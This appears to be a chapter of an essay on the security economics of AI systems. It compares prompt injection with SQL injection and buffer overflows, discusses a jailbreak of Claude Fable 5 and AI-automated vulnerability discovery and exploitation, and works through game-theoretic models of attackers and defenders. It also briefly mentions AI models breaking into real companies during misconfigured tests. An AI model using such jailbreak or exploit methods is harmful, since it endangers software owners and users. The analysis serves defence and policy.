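A company also can't punish a model. Fear of dismissal or prison discourages employees from helping a fraudster and gives them a reason to be careful. A model has no job or freedom to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the people who build or use it. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate. Many legal systems let prosecutors decide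 whether to investigate, but he is right that developers could face liability.

In other respects, a model is easier to supervise than a person. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands as often late in a session as at the start. Anthropic could also search millions of transcripts for past break-ins, whereas an employer can't search its employees' memories. And a developer can fix a weakness shared by every copy of a model it hosts by retraining the model and replacing those copies.

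The comparison becomes unfair when it shifts responsibility to users. If people are seen as the weak point, a vendor can ask for permission at every step and blame the user who approved the wrong one. Anthropic acknowledges that its permission requests put the burden of review on users, and Resilient Cyber argues that human approval isn't working as a meaningful safety control. Clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time in a day hardly amounts to agreeing to bear the risk. The vendor decides how often the agent asks and what it may do without asking, and usually only the vendor has the data to know how rarely people refuse.

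## What happened to earlier kinds of attack, and how AI changes the price

Microsoft's red team expects engineers to bring prompt injection largely under control without eliminating it, as they did with buffer overflows. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* credits that success to several layers of defence and to software designed to be secure from the start. The layers made buffer overflows harder to exploit, while safer programming languages stopped programmers from creating most of them. The forecast is much more reassuring if a similar remedy can prevent most prompt injection vulnerabilities.

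### SQL injection

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and according to David C it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins and data leaks led developers to adopt better methods, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection no matter how many times an attacker tries, but it was difficult to get everyone to use them. A website with 200 queries is still open to attack if its programmers have parameterised only 199. Better defaults helped because a tool that builds safe queries automatically also protects programmers who have never heard of SQL injection.

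David C worries about prompt injection because companies are adding language models to most kinds of application. If they don't design for the flaw, he expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Prompt injection was only named in 2022, so if it took as long to peak as SQL injection did, the worst years would still be well ahead.

### Buffer overflows

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 64 characters for a name. C and C++ don't automatically check that the data fits, so a program can write a 100-character name there, and the extra 36 characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If they overwrite the address of the program's next instruction, an attacker can send the program to instructions hidden in the name. The computer then treats data as instructions, as it does in SQL injection.

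One countermeasure was non-executable memory. The system marks the areas that hold data, and the processor won't run anything stored there. Attackers responded by linking together fragments of the program's own code, which the processor must be able to run. Another countermeasure, randomised memory layout, loads that code in a different place each time, so the attacker doesn't know where to find the fragments. With 65,536 possible places, a blind guess works about once in 65,536 tries, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which somebody may notice. But an attacker who finds a second flaw that reveals one address can often work out the others.

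Both countermeasures leave the overflow in place but make an attacker find more flaws and spend more time and skill combining them. Meanwhile, programmers kept writing new overflows. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, this family of flaws has been the largest source of vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone system, since its first release. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, writes that the layered protections slowed software considerably and took up much of programmers' time, yet gave "insufficient assurance".

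Memory-safe languages such as Rust deal with the flaw itself. The Rust compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and a program that tries to write past the end of a buffer normally stops instead. Google has prioritized such languages in Android since 2019. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, and from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. Google used safe languages mainly for new code rather than rewriting the whole system, and the older code became safer as people found and fixed its flaws.

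Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it depends on a single flaw, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust code contained five undiscovered flaws for every known one, its rate would still be far lower.

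Rust also saved Android's developers work. Changes to Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than changes to C++ code, and engineers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Developers therefore had a reason to prefer the safer language even if they didn't care about security. Most AI defences discussed so far make the system slower or less useful, which gives users a reason to switch them off.

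The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in software that decodes images. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer must ensure some of the memory safety that the compiler normally enforces. Google found the flaw before release, and an older layer of defence would have prevented it from corrupting memory anyway. Android's memory allocator surrounds certain buffers with forbidden areas, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead. The older layers are still useful, and they are more effective now that attackers have fewer flaws to combine.

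### What the forecast requires

Developers can already make prompt injection harder by training models to resist it and by adding detectors, but eliminating the vulnerability from the model is more difficult. Software can check whether a program is writing past the end of a buffer because the buffer has an exact length. There is no comparable test for whether a model is using an email as information or following it as instructions.

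The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is a fixed rule on what an agent may do, like the one that holds the calendar agent to its plan. Such a rule stops prompt injection from causing forbidden actions as reliably as a parameterised query stops SQL injection. But developers have only partial defences against an injection that makes the agent write something false.

Microsoft's forecast is therefore plausible for the damage that prompt injection does, provided that companies restrict their agents. It is much less plausible as a forecast about the models. Reducing buffer overflows also took more than adding defences. Memory-safety flaws still made up three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, and the steep fall came after Google changed how programmers write new code. A company that adds a better detector every year but gives its agents ever more freedom would be adding defences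 without making a comparable change to how it builds its systems.

### Real attackers choose the cheap method

Until recently, attackers had little need to defeat the best defences. Researchers who attack models rely heavily on gradients, calculations of which small changes to an input will most affect a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for real attacks that used gradients and found none.

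The team then obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 pages and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. Fraudsters have known such tricks for decades, and the tricks still worked against a modern detector.

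A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors showed why the price of an attack is hard to measure. The organisers ranked teams by how few times they had to query the detector. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. The winners' attack would be cheaper for someone paying by the query, but someone paying by the hour would probably prefer the third-place team's. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, all from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

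Microsoft's red team reasonably concludes that real attackers avoid resource-intensive methods because jailbreaking most models takes few resources. Defenders therefore gain more from stopping the simple attacks than from stopping an elaborate one that nobody uses, but attackers may turn to the elaborate one as soon as the simple ones fail.

The phishing data also include only pages that made the detector uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely wouldn't be there. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that attackers don't compute gradients, this time for systems that detect network intrusions, but its evidence is earlier work by Apruzzese's group. It does give a good reason to believe the claim, which is that outsiders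 normally can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries.

Collections of real-world cases can mislead in the other direction. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of these attacks on real products without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. In other cases, the attack wouldn't have given a criminal what they were after. Such a case proves that an attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often to expect it.

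David C says that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on AI products, but a reported weakness isn't the same as a theft. Field data on these attacks also have both problems: undetected attacks go unrecorded, and a low count can mean that there was nothing worth stealing. Ten known incidents could be all there were or a tenth of the total. An assistant that only summarises public web pages may go unattacked for years, but that doesn't show what will happen once the same model can make payments.

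### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak can have large consequences even if no criminal uses it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

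The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though the government did lift the controls.

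Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so part of the burden of the fix falls on users. The company still considers it "probably impossible" to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

The episode led Anthropic to propose a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds to what existing tools offer, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. The first two measure what the attacker gains, and the last two measure the effort required. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on gain, however little effort it took to use. The usual measure of a jailbreak, hours of expert work,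 does not account for gain.

### What an attack costs when AI does the work

AI can also lower the cost of attacking ordinary software, which has mostly been the cost of paying experts. AISI tests models on hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

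In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by almost six, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI limited how much text the models could process, so the results understate their ability.

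AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the first range.

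These networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The accidental break-ins during misconfigured tests in 2026 show that models can get into real organisations, but not how well they would do against an alert security team.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* published prices in July 2026. The table pairs each open model with a closed one of similar ability on short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so its figures can't be compared between pairs.

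| Model | Price of one long attack run | Price per short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At the rate of $200 an hour used earlier for expert work, 20 hours would cost $4,000. The prices in the table are for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. Suppose a run with Mythos Preview costs ten times as much as one with Opus, or $850. With six successes in ten attempts, the expected price of a completed attack would be about $1,400, roughly a third of the expert's. The $850 is an assumption, but the example shows that a model can cost much more than those in the table and still be cheaper than a person.

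### The price of finding a flaw

Finding unknown flaws used to be among the most skilled work in computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic automated it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and important.

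A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several flaws. One was 16 years old, and every earlier automated test had missed it.

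Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate job, and progress there was even faster. Anthropic gave its models flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The blog post *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"* points out, citing Anthropic's report, that the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox and other protections, so the 181 exploits wouldn't each take over a real user's browser. The comparison between the two models still shows how quickly one part of the work became easier.

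Mythos Preview also got past the older defences against buffer overflows. On Linux, it gained administrator access with exploits that included ways around the randomised memory layout. On FreeBSD, it linked 20 fragments of the system's own code into an attack that gives someone without a login full control of a file server. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for such exploits in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

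Anthropic sells these models, and outsiders can't yet check most of its claims because the flaws remain secret until the software's owners repair them. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports so people can later confirm that they existed. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic sends reviewers the flaws rated most severe, so the model's ratings of the rest may be less reliable. Ottenheimer, a critic of the project, stresses that not all of the tens of thousands of reported findings are confirmed bugs.

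### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have some advantages. A company can search its code before releasing it, when attackers can't yet see it. Carlini and colleagues compare the situation with fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a standard way to protect important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, though they think attackers could gain more at first.

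Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says about 50 organisations have access, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The head start may be short. In July, AISI found open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It warns that this gap may not hold for the large jump that came with Mythos Preview. Once an open model catches up, its developer can't withdraw it or ban an attacker from using it.

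Repairs can easily take that long. When Anthropic published its results in April, software owners had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. This was partly because testing had begun only about a month earlier, and partly because people were checking the reports by hand to avoid flooding volunteers with them. Anthropic gives owners up to 135 days (about four and a half months) before it publishes the details, which is slightly longer than the shortest lag AISI measured for open models.

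A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Microsoft's red team once broke into an AI video service through a known flaw in an old version of FFmpeg. The owners then updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the rest of the network, so that a future flaw in it would be less useful to an attacker.

Publishing a repair can even help attackers, because they can find the flaw by looking at what changed in the code. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update. If attackers need 20 days to turn the repair into an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If an AI model does it in one day, the company is exposed for 29. AI can also help write and test updates, but a hospital may still have to wait for a safe time to restart its machines.

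### When the barrier is human labour

A defence that relies mainly on making attackers do tedious, skilled work gets weaker as AI models learn to do that work. Randomised memory layout is partly such a defence. AI doesn't improve the odds of a blind guess, but it reduces the labour of finding a second flaw that makes guessing unnecessary. By contrast, an AI system can't try all the keys of a 128-bit cipher, and no amount of labour gets SQL commands through a parameterised query.

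Memory-safe languages prevent memory flaws except in the few operations where their protection doesn't apply. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of those operations, in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared machine. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw would be easy to use for crashing the machine, but the model couldn't turn it into a working takeover. A better model might succeed. Even so, Mythos Preview had to find a flaw in those few operations, whereas in C almost any line that handles memory might contain one.

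The safeguards on AI models also protect them largely by making attacks laborious. AISI's universal jailbreak took seven hours of expert work. Davies and colleagues' attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took months to develop, but a program then carried it out. If models learn to do what AISI's experts do, a search for a universal jailbreak could cost only a modest amount in computing, and an attacker could run a hundred at once. Defenders can automate their testing too, as OpenAI has done for Atlas, but they would have to keep doing so just to keep attacks as expensive as they are now.

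Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the other difficulties and risks of an attack. An attacker who uses a hosted model still needs accounts that the provider hasn't banned, and one who breaks into a company can still go to prison. Failed attempts can also give an attack away, so David C advises companies to log and investigate failed tool calls. Cheap labour makes it easier to try thousands of times, but each try adds to the risk of discovery if the company watches for failures. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how much the models' success depends on nobody watching for attacks.

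## Economic models of attackers and defenders

People can check the claim that a defense raises the cost of attack once they specify what the attacker earns and pays and what the defender stands to lose. Researchers have built several models that include these quantities. Most are simple enough to work through by hand, but few of the quantities have been measured for an AI system.

### How much a defender should spend

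Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect one set of information. Somebody attacks with probability t, the attack succeeds with probability q if the firm does nothing more, and a success costs the firm λ. The expected loss is therefore t × q × λ. If spending z dollars reduces the attacker's chance of success from q to S(z), the firm gains

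tλ(q − S(z)) − z

and should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The value of λ depends heavily on how a company uses its AI model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* gives the example of a language model that could serve as a creative writing assistant or summarise patients' medical records. A break-in would do far more damage in the second case.

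Suppose a firm is certain to be attacked, and a successful attack would cost it $400,000. The attack is certain to succeed if the firm spends nothing on security, and spending z dollars reduces the chance of success to 1/(1 + z/100,000). The firm's total bill (spending plus expected loss) is about $317,000 if it spends $50,000, $300,000 if it spends $100,000, and $333,000 if it spends $200,000. The best amount is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and the attack still has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the chance of success without spending is 50%, the best amount is $41,421, or 20.7% of the original expected loss. If that chance is 25% or less, no spending is worthwhile.

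This curve belongs to one of two families that Gordon and Loeb study. In both, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the second family, protection can be very poor value for a system that is easy to attack. For example, spending $100,000 might reduce a 50% chance of a successful attack to 25%, but a 90% chance only to 81%. If a successful attack would lose the firm $400,000, the second reduction lowers the expected loss by only $36,000, so the firm does better to spend nothing. An agent that obeys most injected instructions may be in this position if its owner can only keep retraining the model.

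Removing the agent's payment tool eliminates the whole risk of fraudulent payments in one change. Gordon and Loeb's model can't represent such a change, because they assume that no finite amount of money makes vulnerable information perfectly secure. That assumption rules out security guarantees from the start. They also assume that new protection has no fixed costs, but a half-finished permission check may protect nothing.

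Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling applies to every curve that meets their general conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, by constructing curves that meet all the conditions but make it best to spend nearly 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition about smoothness, the figure came close to 100%. For example, suppose a firm expects to lose $200,000, and a $180,000 redesign would remove the risk entirely, with each dollar spent removing an equal share of it. The firm should pay for the whole redesign, which is 90% of the expected loss. The 37% ceiling is therefore least relevant to defences that come with a guarantee.

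### Why most possible attacks never happen

Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack constant, so in their model better defence never deters attackers. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts with what the attacker spends and earns. He points out that two billion internet users can't all be in the position of the victim in the traditional threat model, who must block every possible attack because one attacker keeps trying everything. Even if there were two million attackers, each would have a thousand users to attack. Most users ignore most security advice, yet they don't get hacked every day.

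Criminals who want money must earn more on average than they spend:

average gain − cost > 0

The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley and Dinei Florêncio pointed out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

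An attack that works can still lose money if profitable victims are rare and hard to identify. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million would be profitable victims, and an attacker has a test that identifies 90% of them but also wrongly selects 1% of everyone else. The test produces 90 real prospects and 9,999 false ones. If each attack costs $100 and each success brings in $2,000, attacking everyone selected costs about $1,009,000 and earns $180,000.

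If AI software reduced the cost per attack in the same example from $100 to $10, the attacker would spend about $101,000, still earn $180,000 and make a profit. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, where reaching twice as many people costs very little more, from attacks that require work on each victim. He put most kinds of attack in the second group, including fraud that depends on a long personal conversation. A language model can hold that conversation, so some frauds that used to be too laborious may now be profitable.

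Attackers may still find it difficult to turn access into money. A bank can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley argues that the shortage of mules, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft, and he cites reports that stolen bank logins sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A thief who took control of an AI agent that can make irreversible payments would not need mules.

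Some of this evidence is old. Herley's figures for spam income date from around 2010, and ransomware, which he mentions only briefly, has since become a large criminal business. Ransomware attackers don't need to find another buyer for the victim's data, because they sell it back to the victim.

The argument is also about populations, so it offers little reassurance to an obviously attractive target. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs them to be unusually valuable and needs to be able to identify them. Most users are safer because they are hard to tell apart. A company loses that protection when it announces that its new agent handles all supplier payments.

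### A race to find the flaw

Game theory models attackers and defenders together. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it before choosing its own. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies these games to AI oversight, where a defender has too few resources to protect everything and the attacker picks a target.

A small example shows why the defender may want to act at random. A company has two agents but can check only one each day. Hijacking the first earns an attacker $30,000, hijacking the second earns $10,000, and hijacking an agent on a day when it is checked earns nothing. If the company always checks the first, the attacker takes $10,000 from the second. If it chooses at random each day, with a 75% chance of checking the first and a 25% chance of checking the second, the attacker can expect only $7,500 from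 either, so anyone whose attack costs more than that has no reason to try.

Majumdar and Chavan, whose coverage theorems concern whether repeated testing can ever finish, also model what the testing is worth. In their game, the attacker and the defender race to find a single flaw. The defender commits to two rates:

- The discovery rate m is how fast testers find and remove the flaw before anyone exploits it. At 0.1 a day, they take ten days on average.
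- The repair rate μ is how fast the defender ends a break-in. At 0.5 a day, a break-in lasts two days on average.

The attacker then decides how many units of effort, a, to pay for. Each unit costs c and adds r to the attacker's own rate of discovery. Access to the system is worth v a day. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so the expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

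The first unit of effort is the most productive. It brings in about vr/(mμ) and costs c, and if that isn't worthwhile, no larger effort is either. The attacker therefore stays away when

mμ ≥ vr/c

Otherwise the attacker chooses the most profitable level of effort, and the chance of a break-in is

1 − √(mμc/(vr))

In this example, v = $1,000 a day, r = 0.01, c = $100, m = 0.1 and μ = 0.5. Deterrence requires mμ to be at least 0.1, but it is only 0.05. The table shows the result and the effect of two changes.

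| Situation | Chance of a break-in | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 29% | $172 |
| Repairs are twice as fast | 0% | None, so no attack |
| Effort costs the attacker $10 instead of $100 | 78% | $1,206 |

Faster repair deters the attacker because a break-in that lasts one day instead of two is worth half as much. Doubling the discovery rate would deter the attacker equally well. But if the cost of attack fell tenfold, the defender would need to raise mμ, the product of the discovery and repair rates, from 0.05 to 1. The defender could do this by finding flaws in about two days instead of ten and ending break-ins in about 11 hours instead of two days.

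To be deterred, the attacker also has to know about the improvement. Suppose the company doubles its repair speed in secret. The attacker still spends $414 and still gets in 29% of the time. The attacker now loses $121 on average, but the company is just as likely to suffer a break-in, although a shorter one. A defence that works by deterrence is therefore worth more when the defender can prove to outsiders that it exists.

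### When deterrence costs too much

The defender can always deter this attacker by spending enough, but doing so may cost more than it saves. In this example, a break-in costs the company $2,000 a day, or $4,000 in total on average, and the company can improve only its discovery rate, m. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.2 would deter the attacker and cost $1,200, and smaller increases would cost proportionally less.

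| Discovery rate | Spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | $0 | 29% | $1,172 | $1,172 |
| 0.139 | $467 | 17% | $667 | $1,133 |
| 0.2 (deterrence) | $1,200 | 0% | $0 | $1,200 |

Full deterrence is the most expensive of the three. The company does best to buy some protection and accept a one-in-six chance of a break-in, because each further improvement costs the same but prevents less. If full deterrence cost $1,000 or less, the company should buy it, and if it cost more than about $1,414, the company should spend nothing. Majumdar and Chavan prove the general rule behind these thresholds, which precisely defines residual risk as the risk that costs more to remove than to bear.

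The results change if the company can also pay for faster repair. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, which uses arbitrary units, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair when the cost of attack falls to an eighth of its starting value. Compared with the best plan that can only improve discovery, this reduces the expected time under the attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, ending break-ins quickly may be a better investment than trying to prevent every one.

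### Whose loss counts

These calculations assume that the company suffers the whole loss. If its customers bear half the loss, the company's expected loss in the example falls to $586, and its cheapest choice is to spend nothing. The company and its customers together would still be better off if it spent the $467.

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. When a customer in the United States disputed a card payment, the bank generally had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually claim that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and became careless.

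Buyers can't easily correct this by choosing better products. Anderson and Moore use economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will offer at most about $1,500, so owners of good cars won't sell, and the price falls towards $1,000. Most people who buy an AI agent are in the same position. Two vendors may both advertise protection against prompt injection, even though one puts fixed limits on the agent's actions and the other relies on a detector that an adaptive attack would defeat. If buyers can't see the difference, the first vendor can't charge for the extra work.

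Legal theorists say that liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk, and for AI agents that depends on the kind of failure:

- **Developers** train the model and can repair a weakness in every hosted copy at once. They are best placed to deal with jailbreaks and with a model that obeys injected text too readily.
- **Deployers**, the companies that build a model into a product, decide which tools the agent has and which actions need a second check. If an agent that reads strangers' emails can also make unlimited payments, the deployer made that choice.
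- **Users** can avoid pasting suspicious text and can read what they approve, but they approve nearly every request. A contract that makes them responsible for every approved action would put vendors in the position of the British banks.

In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier (2007) calls information security an economics problem rather than a technological one, and expects companies to find the right technical solutions once they are liable for failures. That is too optimistic about prompt injection, since nobody knows how to make a general-purpose model ignore every hostile instruction. But liability could still change what companies do, because a deployer who has to pay for fraudulent transfers has a good reason to limit them.

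The right amount of liability is hard to determine. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* models the incentives of government, software firms and users. In its model, the best share of liability for software patches depends on how large the losses could be and on the likelihood of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. A developer that had to pay for all losses might block many harmless requests, and users who bore none of the losses might become as careless as the British bank staff.

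### Where the assumptions fail

Some attackers don't want money. A vandal or a spy may only care about getting in, so the difficulty of selling stolen access doesn't protect anyone from them. Majumdar and Chavan's game can include such attackers if v stands for whatever the access is worth to them, though nobody can look up that value. If a government values access at $10,000 a day instead of $1,000, the effect is the same as a tenfold fall in the cost of effort, and the chance of a break-in is again 78%. The game also doesn't fit the AI models that broke into real companies during misconfigured tests, since nobody had weighed the profit from those attacks against their cost.

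Faster repair deters only attackers who earn more the longer they stay. Someone who reads a company's email every day does, but a thief may copy a customer database in ten minutes. If the attacker gets a single payment G on entry, the condition for deterrence becomes m ≥ Gr/c, which does not depend on the repair rate. With G at $2,000 and the other values as before, m must rise to 0.2 no matter how quickly the company responds.

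The game also models only one flaw in one system, while an attack on a popular AI model may work against many companies. If the attacker can use the same flaw against 100 companies at once, v becomes $100,000 a day for the same effort, and the chance of a break-in rises to 93%. A single company can hardly deter that attacker, because mμ would have to rise 200-fold. The developer of the shared model is better placed because one repair protects all 100 companies, but it will pay for enough testing only if it bears enough of their losses.

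Shared flaws are also a problem for insurers. An insurer might cover 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies rely on the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. Anderson and Moore report that insurers find such risks unattractive and charge more for them. Anderson and Moore also doubt that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made software vendors liable for everything.

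Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent losses larger than it can pay. A developer worth $50 million that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage imposes an expected loss of $50 million on the world. But it can pay at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000, and it will choose its level of protection based on that smaller figure. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for a different reason. Few people would treat a small chance of disaster as equivalent to its expected loss.

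### Calculating without measurements

In the worked example, the chance of a break-in depends on five invented inputs. If each could be half or twice its stated value, that chance could range from 0% to about 88%. Majumdar and Chavan say their parameters are illustrative, and Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to find the probabilities their model needs. Published results on AI defences don't supply these inputs either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* warns that its cost figures come from different problems and workloads, so even ranking the defences by those figures would be uninformative.

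Some conclusions don't require the missing numbers. If Majumdar and Chavan's formula is right, doubling the discovery rate and doubling the repair rate reduce the chance of a break-in equally, whatever the other values are. A company that cares mainly about that chance therefore only needs to know which is cheaper. A tenfold fall in the cost of attack also always raises the level of mμ needed for deterrence tenfold. Such results can help a company compare two plans, but they can't establish that an attacker will stay away, or justify a security budget of 37% or any other percentage.

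Anderson and Moore suggest that if people can sell newly found flaws, the price shows roughly what it costs to find one. A developer could offer a standing reward for a universal jailbreak and raise it until somebody claims it. This would help to estimate c/r, the attacker's cost of searching, but not v, because the reward a researcher accepts doesn't show what a criminal would have earned with the jailbreak.

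## What this means for defence priorities

A company rarely knows enough about its attackers to calculate an ideal security budget, but it can usually answer four simpler questions:

- How much is success worth to the attacker?
- Can anyone undo the harm?
- How often can the attacker try again?
- Will one successful attack work everywhere?

The answers are often enough to decide whether to make attacks harder, set a limit that holds even if an attacker tricks the model, or not deploy the system.

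### Three systems

| | Refund assistant | Agent that pays suppliers | Model able to help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one success | At most $50 | Perhaps $200,000 | Not measured in money |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Mostly | Often not | No |
| Further attempts | Limited by orders and accounts | Nearly free, by email | Limited only if the provider bans accounts effectively |
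| Reuse | Any customer can copy the trick | Other companies with the same agent | Anyone who learns the method |
| What it needs | Higher attack costs and a cap on the total | A fixed limit on payments | Strong evidence of low risk, or no deployment |

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can grant refunds of up to $50, and the payment software enforces the cap. If a lie to the assistant works 1% of the time, an attempt brings in at most 50 cents on average. If each attempt also takes $2 worth of the customer's time, the customer loses at least $1.50 on average, so few people will bother.

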